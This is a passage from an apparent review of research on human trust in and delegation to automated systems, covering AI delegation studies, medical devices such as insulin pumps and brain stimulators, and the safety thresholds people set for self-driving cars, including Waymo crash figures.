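Even at the highest trust rating, participants chose to verify in most trials. When they rated their trust 3 or 4, counted here as high trust, they kept some control in 172 of 217 trials (79.3%). Greater trust made people much less likely to reject the AI but had less effect on whether they checked it. Participants fully delegated with low trust in only three of 392 trials. In this study, high trust was therefore nearly necessary for giving up control completely, but far from sufficient.

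As in the invoice example, a quick check can be worth making even when a system is good, and checking a short video takes little time. A person with conditional trust and a high standard would behave this way, but so would someone who would keep checking however good the system became. The study can't distinguish between them because it didn't include a question about what would make people stop checking.

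Errors reduced delegation even after adjustment for trust. Chiatti and colleagues assigned some participants to versions of the test that included deliberately wrong answers. These participants' adjusted odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about a sixth of other participants' odds. However, only 13 people were in those groups, and the confidence interval is wide (0.05 to 0.63).

Two other results have little to do with reliability. With each successive video, the odds of a stronger choice rose by about 22%, although trust showed no such trend. From the first video to the seventh, that would more than triple the odds. Participants might have been learning, getting used to the AI or getting tired. Participants who saw an editable diagram of the events beside the answer were also more willing to delegate, but their delegation did not match their trust any better. Only 28 people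 saw the diagram, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. If the effect is real, a designer could persuade people to give up control by changing how an answer looks.

The choices had no consequences, since nobody handed over a later task. The participants were unpaid volunteers who knew a lot about AI, and 31 of the 87 who opened the test did not complete a full session. People with less technical knowledge might check less because they don't know how, or more because they are wary.

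### What people would rather keep

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, and asked about a much wider range of activities. Each respondent considered nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, such as travel, personal finance and mental health. For each scenario, they rated how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

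This wording presupposes that the AI can do the task. Even so, respondents wanted it to do none of the work in 16.0% of cases and all of it in only 15.0%. Travel had the highest average score, at 2.40. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51, with 31.8% of answers being "none". Some of those respondents may believe that comfort should come from a person, even if an AI could provide it reliably. Others may have doubted that an AI able to do the task would do it well, since reliability was not part of the question.

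A statistical model estimated how each factor was related to the 0-to-4 score when the others stayed the same. It also adjusted for respondents' backgrounds and the area of life. Except for previous use, which is a yes-or-no question, each coefficient is the difference that goes with one more point on a rating scale:

| Factor | Coefficient | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent | +0.473 | Yes |
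| Wanting the AI to lead in joint work | +0.200 | Yes |
| Having used AI for this task before | +0.164 | Yes |
| Expecting to save money | +0.074 | Yes |
| Expecting extra expense | +0.031 | No |
| Thinking the task needs collaboration | +0.012 | No |
| Effect on one's own well-being or identity | +0.012 | No |
| Concern about privacy | +0.003 | No |
| Effect on the well-being of others | −0.019 | No |
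| Worry that life would become less fulfilling | −0.077 | Yes |

Trust has by far the largest coefficient. Someone who trusts the AI two points more than an otherwise similar respondent would want it to do almost one step more of the work. The second-largest coefficient, for wanting the AI to lead, is less informative than its size suggests, because that preference is close to wanting the AI to do more.

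The result for fulfilment supports the earlier argument that some activities are worth doing oneself. People who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it, even after controlling for trust. But the effect is small. Extreme worry is associated with a difference of about 0.3 points compared with no worry, while the difference across the full range of trust is almost 1.9 points. Fulfilment might matter much more for writing songs than for booking flights, but these figures are averages over all nine areas, and Wheeler and colleagues did not test whether its effect varies between them.

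In their own words, many respondents described a middle ground between keeping a task and giving it up. One wanted the AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and present it as a recurring preference, but their own coding gives it weaker support than that suggests. Respondents explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8% of the usable descriptions, while in 48.0% they asked the AI to carry out the task or act on their behalf. In 66.2% they asked for help or collaboration, which may imply that they stay in charge, though they did not say so. The survey collected these descriptions only from people who wanted the AI to do at least some of the work.

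Like Chiatti and colleagues, Wheeler and colleagues measured intentions. Respondents were not reacting to a mistake they had seen an agent make, such as cancelling the wrong flight, and 61.9% had a positive or very positive attitude to AI. Patients who depend on a medical device every day live with the results of their choices, though interviews with them cover far fewer people.

### Whether wanting to delegate improves the judgment

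Cause and effect could be partly reversed in all of this evidence. People might decide they want to be rid of a task and then judge the machine reliable because that makes the decision easier to accept. A tired manager who wants to stop reading invoices has a motive to believe the program pays them correctly. Patton traces a version of this idea to Sheridan, who suggested in 1989 that depending on automation leads people to trust it more, because they want to trust the things they depend on.

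Wheeler and colleagues' survey can't rule out that wanting to delegate raised people's reported trust, rather than the reverse. Respondents reported both in the same sitting, and someone who had just said they wanted an AI to do a whole task might be reluctant to admit distrusting it. The coefficient for previous use is equally ambiguous. Using AI for a task may have shown people that it works, or people who were keen to delegate may have been the first to try it.

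The experiments give firmer evidence that faults lower trust. Lee and Moray chose when the pump would fail, so the operators' wishes can't have caused the faults. The evidence that lower trust makes people take control is weaker, because the researchers didn't control trust directly. A fault might have lowered trust and separately made operators take over, for instance to rescue the batch. Biswas and colleagues used beliefs that participants reported before each choice, but a lasting wish to delegate could still have influenced both the beliefs and the choices.

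There is some evidence that people begin judging a machine's reliability before they have any evidence about that particular machine. In the same experiment, people's first estimate of the AI's accuracy was about 8 points higher for each additional point on a five-point measure of their general tendency to trust automation. This tendency is a disposition, not a wish to avoid work, but it means that two people can watch the same ten answers and reach different conclusions because they started with different estimates.

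One finding from Chiatti and colleagues is slight evidence against the idea that wanting to delegate inflates trust. Their participants became more willing to delegate as the session went on, but their trust in the AI did not rise. If that willingness had been raising their opinion of the AI, trust should have risen too. The session was short, though, and delegating gave nobody any free time, so the motive to delegate may have been weak.

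A direct test would keep the machine's record the same and vary how much people want to give up the task. Researchers could have half the participants check invoices by hand for an hour and the other half for five minutes, then show everyone the same list of a program's successes and failures and ask how reliable the program is. If the people who worked for an hour gave higher estimates, tedium would have raised their opinion of the program.

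## How people who live with automatic medical devices decide

Someone who lets a machine control their insulin dosing risks dangerously low blood sugar in the night, whereas participants in the delegation experiments risked at most a small bonus. Interviews with people who depend on medical devices show how they decide when the risks are this serious, although each study covers only a few people. Some interviewees were also judging devices they had only heard described, and people's views can change once they have used one.

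### Eight weeks with a fully closed loop

Lakshman and colleagues interviewed eleven people with type 1 diabetes, eight men and three women aged 26 to 66. On average they had lived with diabetes for 20 years and used a pump for eight. They came from a trial of 26 adults whose blood sugar had been running too high. Each participant spent eight weeks on the fully closed-loop system and eight on their usual pump with a glucose sensor.

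The system's algorithm runs in a phone app. It compares the sensor's readings with a target, which the user can set between 4.4 and 11.0 millimoles per litre, and sets the pump's dose accordingly. It adjusts the dose again when later readings show the effect. Because nobody enters meals into the app, the algorithm can respond to one only after glucose starts to rise, and the insulin then takes time to work. Glucose control was therefore better overnight than after breakfast.

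Users of this system see far more evidence of how well it works than most people who rely on a machine. The app shows a graph of their glucose, so they can check whether it came down after dinner and stayed level overnight. An alarm warns them of low readings. A 55-year-old man cared most about whether his glucose was in the target range when he got up at seven. But the graph uses the same sensor as the algorithm, so a faulty sensor could cause a wrong dose and hide the mistake. A 42-year-old woman avoided this problem for the first day or two by also checking her glucose manually.

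Another participant, a man of 32, tested how the algorithm would respond by eating no carbohydrates on some days and half a cake and a packet of biscuits on others. Two men limited the risk while they had little experience of the system. One saw fewer clients for two weeks, and the other worked close to home for about a month so that he could rush indoors for food. A man of 33 needed at least a week to stop intervening. He realised that if he kept making changes, the system could not do its job and he would not find out how well it worked by itself.

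The first few days could also be misleading. Two participants had more episodes of low blood sugar while the algorithm was adapting to them. These users still came to trust the pump, whereas people in the colour-identification experiment described earlier who started with a poor aid lost trust in it even as it improved. Lakshman and colleagues recommend warning new users about the adjustment period.

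With the system, participants' glucose was in the target range 50.0% of the time, or 12 hours a day, compared with 36.2%, or just under nine hours, with their usual treatment. This was still less than doctors recommend, but all eleven interviewees were interested in using the system if it went on sale. Most found it good enough because it controlled their blood sugar better than they had, with much less work.

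Their trust did not extend to every part of the system. The man who carried his old pump as a backup said that the new system had always worked, but also that its battery had failed several times without warning. He seems to have trusted the algorithm's dosing more than the equipment that delivered it. Lee and See call this functional specificity, and here it was reasonable because the system can't deliver a dose when the battery is flat.

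Trust is conditional only if people can take control back, and doing so was harder than some expected. Most interviewees struggled when they had to count carbohydrates again at the end of the trial. Almost all recovered the habit within days, but one man still sometimes forgot to enter a dose several months later.

These interviews don't show that everyone comes to trust such a system. If one user in ten never did, a random group of eleven would still include none of those people 31% of the time (0.9^11 ≈ 0.31). These eleven also knew that the interviewer belonged to the research team, which may have discouraged criticism. In questionnaires from the wider trial, scores for distress about diabetes and confidence about avoiding low blood sugar did not differ significantly from those under usual treatment. Interviews with so few people are useful for learning what reasons people have, but they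 cannot show how common those reasons are or what caused a change of mind.

### Leaving the settings to the clinic

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver electrical pulses to the brain. *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* reports on interviews with 52 Parkinson's patients before surgery and three and six months after. Clinicians chose the stimulator settings at appointments, and patients could only switch the device on or off. Patients who gave up control therefore gave it to clinicians, not to an algorithm that adjusted the device.

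The researchers expected patients to want more control after surgery, but the patients wanted less. The table covers the 39 patients with complete interview records and shows the preferences they gave reasons for.

| Control wanted over the stimulator | Before surgery | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control, including the settings | 48.7% | 51.2% | 30.8% |
| Control shared with the clinical team | 46.2% | 33.3% | 48.7% |
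| No control beyond the on/off switch | 53.8% | 59.0% | 76.9% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because patients could give reasons for more than one answer. At six months, 30 patients (76.9%) gave reasons for wanting no control and 19 gave reasons for sharing it, so at least ten gave reasons for both. The 76.9% therefore includes people who still wanted some control.

Patients' reasons for not wanting control included trust in the team and not feeling qualified to choose the settings. One patient wanted no control because the programmer "does it and that's working great", which is conditional trust in a person's work rather than in an autonomous system. Patients who wanted to share control often wanted to be able to report a problem and have the team take it seriously.

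Improvement in patients' movement scores was only weakly correlated with change in how much control they wanted (−0.10), and the correlation was not clearly different from zero. A study of this size could miss a weak relationship, and the scores may not measure what matters most to patients. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who give up control have judged the machine's performance, at least as clinicians measure it.

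Some patients also changed what they meant by "control". Before surgery, several thought that having only an on/off switch gave them no control, but by the end they felt it gave them primary control.

### Stimulation that adjusts itself

In 2016, Klein and colleagues asked 15 people about self-adjusting stimulators. All 15 had received their own implants in trials for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* reports that they were divided about the idea, but that most were also uncomfortable with sole or primary control themselves and preferred the clinical team to control the settings. Someone who objects to the algorithm may therefore want a clinician to decide instead. *Using brain-computer interfaces* reports that participants also said the new device would require more trust in researchers to keep their data secure,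 and that some found it hard to understand all the risks.

Researchers who develop this technology have similar concerns. For *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020) interviewed 23 researchers, 22 of whom worked specifically on self-adjusting stimulation. Of the 23, 65% were worried about automatic adjustment and programming, and 57% raised the issue of patients' autonomy and control over stimulation.

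A self-adjusting stimulator changes its stimulation when it detects a pattern of brain activity that accompanies a symptom. If the pattern is an unreliable sign of the symptom, the device will act at the wrong time. One researcher imagined a patient whose device misidentifies their happiness at a family wedding as hypomania, an abnormally elevated mood. The device changes the stimulation, and the patient becomes depressed again or has more obsessive symptoms.

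If a stimulator changes a patient's mood, the patient might not realise that the device was responsible, because it adjusts automatically. An insulin user can look at a graph or prick a finger, and someone with a tremor can see whether it has stopped. But a patient whose stimulator affects mood has to judge the device using feelings that it may be altering. This makes conditional trust harder to maintain, even if the device is just as reliable, so a clinician or relative may have to help watch for mistakes.

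One researcher suggested that the brain stimulator could alert patients before changing the stimulation and let them override it. Some trials already give patients a controller that switches the device back to conventional stimulation. However, some researchers were reluctant to give much control to patients whose electrodes stimulate the brain's reward circuit, because those patients might overuse the stimulation. They were more willing to give control to people with tremor. How much control patients should have therefore depends partly on whether they could harm themselves with it, as well as on how well the algorithm works.

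### Devices that people have only imagined

Cabrera, Munoz and Mehta (2024), in *Neuroethical considerations and attitudes about neurostimulation as a fatigue countermeasure*, interviewed 20 emergency responders about a device that would monitor fatigue and counter it with a weak electric current through the scalp. None of them depended on the device. All were American men, with nearly 18 years of experience on average. Fourteen brought up who would control the device, and only one of them openly wanted the stimulation to be automatic. Some wanted the device only to monitor fatigue, and the others preferred to keep control, at least until they were comfortable with the system or trusted it.

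Several people described what would persuade them. One was hesitant but would try the device after looking at the research. Another thought automation would be "a great thing" once the technology had become an industry standard. Unlike the insulin users, who tested their devices themselves, he would rely on other people's experience.

Better performance would not remove every objection. One responder worried that the current might start while he was putting a needle into a patient's vein, which could happen even if the device correctly detected that he was tired. Another would not want anything to control his brain without his permission. Six worried about misuse, including by employers who might push tired staff further instead of hiring more. That worry could grow if the device worked well, because employers would gain more from using it.

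Brain-computer interfaces turn brain signals into commands for a machine. *Qualitative assessment of patients’ attitudes and expectations toward BCIs* (Schicktanz, Amelung and Rieger, 2015) reports the views of ten people in Germany who were shown a video of a woman using one to move a robotic arm and eat chocolate. Nine had conditions that limited their movement, and the tenth had cared for her father, who had a progressive form of paralysis. None had used such an interface. Six were in favour of the technology, two were ambivalent and two were against it.

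Interviewees with more experience of advanced assistive technology had more detailed concerns about error rates and malfunctions. One man with paralysis in all four limbs liked technical devices, but he expected these interfaces to make many errors and users to get too little help. A lower error rate or better support might have persuaded him. Others worried about surgery, and one man with progressive paralysis was especially positive about versions that would not require it.

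Only one of the ten mentioned Frankenstein's monster, and he did not think the feeling was a good enough reason to reject the technology. Ten people are too few to show that this fear is rare among patients. The user controlled the robotic arm in the video, so viewers had less reason to fear losing control than they would with a machine that acts by itself.

Views about imagined devices are weak evidence of what people will do, since insulin users became less apprehensive with experience and Parkinson's patients changed their minds about control. These views are better evidence of what people want to know before they agree to try a device.

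### When trust comes from having more control

In the examples so far, trust has mostly made people willing to give up control. *Neuromusculoskeletal Arm Prostheses* (Middleton and Ortiz-Catalan, 2020) describes people who came to trust a device because it gave them more control. Middleton interviewed three Swedish men who had each lost an arm above the elbow and had used a new artificial arm every day for two to six years. The arm attaches to the bone, and electrodes implanted in the muscles pick up the signals that move it.

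All three had previously used arms with electrodes on the skin. Electrical interference, for example from a stove, could make the hand open or the elbow move when they did not want it to. This stopped with the implanted electrodes. One man said he now trusted the arm enough to carry a glass of wine, which he would never have done before. He relied on it more only because it now did what he told it to.

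As the arm improved, he also expected more of it. When the new arm made an unwanted movement, he treated it as a fault and contacted the engineers, though he would have accepted it as a limitation with skin electrodes. Even after years of daily use, two of the three men still looked at the hand to confirm that it had gripped something.

The same man had gone without any artificial arm for nearly 12 years because his first one was so cumbersome. Interviews with current users seldom include people who have given up on a device, so the interviews probably make devices seem more acceptable than they are.

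People can feel in control of a brain-computer interface for similar reasons. Kögel, Jox and Friedrich (2020), in *What is it like to use a BCI?*, interviewed nine people who had tried one, eight of them successfully. For some, feeling in control depended on how often the machine did what they intended. One estimated that it carried out the right command about 95% of the time, and still felt that he was the one acting.

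When the interface made a mistake, two of the men blamed themselves for not concentrating. One of them then wondered whether the machine had measured his brain activity poorly. People can match their trust to a machine's reliability only if they know which errors it caused. A user who blames himself for the machine's errors will trust it too much, and the reverse mistake will lead him to trust it too little. An insulin user has a similar problem when deciding whether a high reading came from a slow algorithm or an unusually large dinner.

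### What people compare the device with

People judge a device partly by what they would have to do without it. For the insulin users, the alternative was counting carbohydrates at every meal, which one man had done for about 17 years. Lee and Moray's rule, that operators choose automatic control when they trust the machine more than themselves, does not fully describe this choice. A person may be confident that she can work out the right dose and still let the pump do it because she is tired of the task.

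Without an assistive device, many people with severe disabilities would depend on a carer. Schicktanz and colleagues found that interviewees who were less satisfied with the help they received hoped for more from brain-computer interfaces. Some disliked the physical contact or having to stay polite to someone they depended on. A person who wants to wash in private may prefer a robotic arm even if a carer is far more reliable.

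The comparison can also make people less willing to accept a new device. Interviewees who were very satisfied with their existing technology tended to have little interest in brain-computer interfaces. Few of the people Kögel and colleagues interviewed saw the interface as a realistic replacement for what they already used. Most could still move enough to operate more efficient technology.

### Trust in the people behind the device

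Patients also have to decide whether to trust the people who supply, adjust and repair a device. One participant in the insulin trial felt safe partly because healthcare staff could see the glucose readings. The Parkinson's patients relied on the clinical team to choose their settings. Relying on clinicians can be reasonable, since they have seen the device work in many patients and each patient knows only his own case. But trial teams may watch their patients more closely than an ordinary clinic could, so people who trust a device during a trial may have less reason to trust it afterwards.

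A patient might also judge correctly that an implant works well and still lose its benefit because support ends or nobody will pay for a new battery. *AI-driven neural implants for vision and hearing* (van Stuijvenberg, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reports that Second Sight discontinued its retinal implant for financial reasons in 2019. Among the researchers Muñoz and colleagues interviewed, 39% were concerned about patients' access to care and maintenance after a trial. Some patients could not afford to maintain or replace their stimulators.

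Evidence about how well a device performs cannot settle these concerns, because a patient would also need to know who will repair it, who will pay for it, and who can see its data.

### More automation and more independence

Automation can give people more control over their lives even as they give up control of a task. Users of automated insulin systems described eating out more freely, sleeping through the night and being able to concentrate at work. The Parkinson's patients whose desire to control the stimulator fell more tended to report a greater increase in control over their lives. The correlation was modest (−0.31) and does not show which change caused the other. Feeling more in control of life might make the settings seem less important, or leaving the settings to the clinic might give people more time and energy for other things.

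Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues interviewed eleven people, including three current or former users of a retinal implant and three users of cochlear implants, which restore some hearing. Participants welcomed the idea of implants that would use AI to improve artificial vision or hearing, which were still hypothetical, because they might help them do more for themselves. They also wanted to keep enough control over the technology, and predictive functions raised concerns that they would have less.

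Greater freedom can have drawbacks. A 28-year-old man in the insulin trial found himself eating more junk food because he no longer had to think about what he ate. Some people who discussed brain-computer interfaces feared that they would come to depend on technicians instead of carers. That might still be an improvement for someone who would need a technician once a month instead of a carer every day, but not if the device often broke down and nobody came to repair it.

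## How reliable is reliable enough?

The insulin users accepted a system that kept their glucose in range only half the time because they had done worse by themselves, but nobody would accept a car that stayed in its lane half the time. Researchers have used accident statistics, laboratory experiments and surveys to look for the good-enough threshold, the level of performance at which people will accept less control. Their answers range from being right 70% of the time, for an aid, to being hundreds of times safer than today's traffic, for a car.

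### Risks that people choose

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate how much risk people find acceptable from what they already did. He compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits and concluded that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those others impose on them.

His method, known as revealed preference, depends on a strong assumption. As Liu, Wang and Vincent explain in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, it takes for granted that society has already reached a nearly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of existing technology. A new technology is then acceptable if it is no riskier than an old one with similar benefits. By this standard, a self-driving car would only have to be as safe as a human driver.

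Critics objected that accident statistics show what people put up with, which may not be what they find acceptable. Someone who drives to work because there is no bus has not judged the number of road deaths acceptable. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues therefore asked people directly. Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They generally considered current risks too high, and their ratings showed little relation between an activity's risks and its benefits, which suggests that the two were not optimally balanced.

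Later evidence supported part of Starr's idea. When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study almost 40 years later, people ranked the risks in much the same way, and dread had become more important. The later ratings of dread also depended more on whether people had chosen a risk and could control it.

Asking people what risk they would accept can produce answers that don't match what they do. According to Liu and colleagues, people in such studies say that driving would have to be five to eight times less risky to be acceptable, yet most people travel by car anyway. Neither method shows what risk people would be justified in accepting.

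The distinction between chosen and imposed risks is hard to apply to driverless cars because the same car creates both. The passenger chose to take the risk, but a cyclist in the next lane did not. A car that is safe enough for its passenger may therefore not be safe enough to be allowed on the road.

### The 70% estimate for diagnostic aids

Wickens and Dixon (2007) used laboratory results to look for a minimum level of reliability. They pooled 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids, which tell people whether something is present, such as a fault in a machine. They fitted a straight line to the comparisons in these studies, relating the aid's reliability to how much better or worse people performed with it than without it. The line crossed zero at a reliability of about 70%, below which people did worse with the aid than without it.

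People can ignore a bad aid, but *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that they may keep depending on one that falls below the reliability limit, even when they would do better to ignore its advice. The paper puts that limit closer to 75%.

A simple model shows why the limit can't be a general standard. Let *h* be a person's accuracy without help, *r* the aid's accuracy and *p* the share of cases in which the person follows the aid without thinking further. Then

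accuracy with the aid = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

change in accuracy = *p* × (*r* − *h*)

An aid helps if it is more accurate than the person using it and harms if it is less accurate, however often the person follows it. Suppose an aid is right 70% of the time and people follow it in half of all cases. Someone who would score 60% alone rises to 65%, while someone who would score 90% alone falls to 80%. In this model, a limit near 70% mostly reflects how well people could do the laboratory tasks unaided. The model leaves out people who know when an aid tends to be wrong and can therefore benefit even from a poor one.

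A system's reliability figure may also depend on how it is measured. US air traffic controllers use a program called a conflict probe, which predicts when two aircraft will come too close. According to a technical note from the FAA, the US aviation authority, the same probe can appear very accurate or very inaccurate depending on the method analysts use. The same was true of the seizure detector discussed earlier.

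The 70% estimate applies to machines that give advice, where a person can still reject a wrong warning. It doesn't show how reliable a machine must be to act alone. An insulin pump that gave the right dose 70% of the time would be very dangerous.

### How many times safer than a human driver

The best-known estimate for self-driving cars comes from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), which surveyed 499 people in China. Each respondent judged a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, for either human-driven or self-driving cars. They rated each risk "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept", and were not asked how many times safer self-driving cars should be.

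For each risk, the researchers calculated the share of people who chose one of the last two answers. Fewer people accepted a risk as deaths became more frequent, and the researchers fitted a curve to this relationship for each type of car. They could then find the risk that half the respondents, for example, would accept from each type, and calculate the ratio between the two. On average, people required self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars.

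A later survey in South Korea used the same method. The table gives annual deaths per million people, and its first two rows show the risk that half the participants accepted.

| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable with human-driven cars | 10 | 2.1 |
| Acceptable with self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Actual road deaths, by estimates from the time | 85 | 188 |

Dividing the first row by the second gives a ratio of about 4.5 in South Korea and 4.2 in China. Over a range of acceptance rates, the ratios averaged 5.5 and 4.7. People asked for lower ratios for injuries, 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

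The last row gives a much stricter standard. For half the participants to find the risk acceptable, self-driving cars would have to be about 38 times safer than actual traffic in South Korea and 376 times safer in China. But participants' limit for human-driven cars was also far below the actual death rate, so these answers are better read as the safety people hope for than as the risk at which they would refuse to travel. The ratio between the limits for the two types of car is more informative, because both groups answered the same questions and had the same reasons to give strict answers. It is still approximate, because interviewers found participants in places such as parks and shopping malls, and many people find it hard to tell a risk of one in a million from one in ten million.

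Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when the two types of car are equally safe. They asked 273 South Korean students to imagine either a human-driven or a self-driving taxi with the average safety of all human drivers. Another 120 people imagined a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe, and the researchers compared their answers with those about the human driver. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 10.

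| Self-driving taxi compared with human driver | Equally safe | Five times as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to ride | 1.48 lower | 0.46 lower |
| Trust | 1.05 lower | 0.10 lower |
| Fear and dread | 2.99 higher | 1.85 higher |

When the taxi was five times as safe, the differences in willingness and trust were too small to distinguish from chance, but about 60% of the extra fear remained.

Participants trusted the autonomous taxi less even after reading that it was equally safe. Some may not have believed this. Others may have wanted more than a low crash rate, such as a driver who could help in an emergency. Asking survey participants to assume that a machine is safe therefore does not fully separate the two claims in conditional trust, because their answers can still reflect doubts about its safety.

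### Drivers who think they are better than average

"Safer than a human driver" usually means safer than the average driver. *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, a 1,203-participant replication of a 1981 study, again found that most drivers rated their skill and safety above average. These drivers may therefore doubt that a system that is safer than the average driver is safer than they are.

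Suppose that the average driver has ten crashes in some large number of miles, and that a self-driving car is 20% safer. A driver who believes she is 50% safer than average will make this comparison:

| Driver | Crashes over the same distance |
|---|---|
| Average human driver | 10 |
| Self-driving car, 20% safer than average | 8 |
| The driver, as she sees herself | 5 |

A driver who believes she would have five crashes for every eight the car has will see the car as 60% more dangerous than driving herself. If she is actually average, she turns down a car that would have prevented two of every ten crashes she would have had.

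In *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, Nees (2019) reports an online survey of American drivers. Most wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed their own driving to be before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one, buy one, or allow them on public roads. This requirement is harder to defend for public roads, because a self-driving car there may replace a much worse driver than the person answering.

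*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) measured the effect in two national surveys and an experiment. In the first survey, 1,745 Americans estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. They also gave the minimum level of safety at which they would ride with either a self-driving car or a human ride-sharing driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. People who rated their own driving more highly demanded more safety. At the higher levels of safety, people were also less willing to ride in a self-driving car than with an equally safe human driver, a form of the algorithm aversion described earlier.

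People couldn't rate themselves as worse than average on that survey's scale, so the second survey asked 896 people what percentage of drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%. The second survey was also flawed, because its examples described a car as 10% or 50% safer in terms of a passenger's risk of death, but its answer scale was the percentage of drivers the car had to be safer than. A car that is safer than 75% of drivers does not necessarily have 75% fewer crashes, so the answers can't be converted into a multiple like Liu and colleagues' figure.

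Some people who think they drive more safely than average are right. If nine out of ten drivers have one crash each and the tenth has eleven, the average is two, so the nine are each 50% safer than average. A car that is 20% safer than average would have 1.6 crashes, more than any of those nine drivers. Yet if all ten switched to such cars, the total would fall from 20 crashes to 16. Everyone else on the road would therefore have a reason to want all ten to switch, even though each of the nine careful drivers would have a reason to keep driving.

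But skewed crash rates can't explain the second survey. Only half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver, so many respondents must have overrated themselves.

If inflated self-ratings caused the high demands, correcting those ratings should lower the demands. Shariff and colleagues tested this with 1,925 people, telling about half that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one example. This group placed themselves at the 61st percentile of drivers on average, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also demanded less of human drivers, but not significantly less of self-driving cars. Overconfidence may therefore explain less of the resistance to self-driving cars than the surveys suggest. People who rated themselves highly in the surveys may also have tended to give high answers to other questions.

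### The cost of waiting

Setting a high safety threshold can lead to more deaths. Kalra and Groves, in a 2017 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared policies that would allow self-driving cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average driver. They estimated that allowing them at 10% would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they were nearly perfect. The cars would start saving lives earlier, and experience on the road would help them improve sooner.

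The estimate assumes that people would use the cars. Shariff and colleagues point out that cars only 10% safer would still have many crashes, which could put people off using them for years. If that happened, introducing the cars early might save fewer lives than waiting for better ones. In 2017 there were few driverless cars from which to learn how strongly the public would react.

Uncertainty is also a reason for caution, and a better one than overconfidence. Nobody knows a new car's crash rate precisely until it has driven many millions of miles. If engineers estimate that a car is 10% safer but could be wrong by 30 percentage points in either direction, it might be 20% more dangerous. A regulator who wants to be confident that the car is at least as safe as the average driver therefore needs the estimated safety improvement to be well above zero. This justifies a margin that shrinks as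 evidence accumulates, but not a permanent demand for cars four or five times as safe.

### The record of driverless taxis

Waymo reports that its driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area by the end of June 2026. It also reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

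Waymo has an interest in these figures. Its crash counts come from reports that federal rules require it to file, but Waymo chose the comparison with human drivers, which it based on police records and adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive. It also raised the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without that increase, the human rate would drop from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

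The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers, using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which excluded minor bumps. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles met that standard. The researchers still relied on Waymo for the mileage, which companies do not have to disclose. Jacobs gives the resulting crash rates in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

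| Data | Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Times safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 5.6 |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | about 19 |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | Serious enough to report to police | 4.06 | 1.28 | 3.2 |

The IIHS found that Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than that of human drivers, which agrees closely with Waymo's own figure. By that measure, the taxis are already safer than Liu and colleagues' participants required for injuries. There are still too few deaths to draw a conclusion about fatal crashes. Even the combined figure for serious injuries and deaths is based on only about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

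How safe autonomous cars appear depends heavily on the human drivers they are compared with. Waymo's injury rate is similar in Phoenix (0.56 per million miles) and San Francisco (0.67), but the reported reduction is 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco. The difference comes almost entirely from the human rate, which Waymo puts at 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The IIHS, which also counted less serious crashes and covered earlier years, found Waymo's rate only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on few miles.

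The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes two stricter standards. Waymo uses an imaginary driver who is never impaired and always watching the road, while the safety researcher Phil Koopman proposes a "careful and competent" driver who adapts to the situation. To take an invented example, if impaired drivers covered 10% of the miles and had 40% of the injury crashes, the other drivers' rate would be two-thirds of the average, or about 2.5 per million miles. Waymo's rate would then be 73% lower than theirs, compared with 82% lower than the average. Other critics, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), say that comparing new cars full of sensors with an ageing human fleet mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works.

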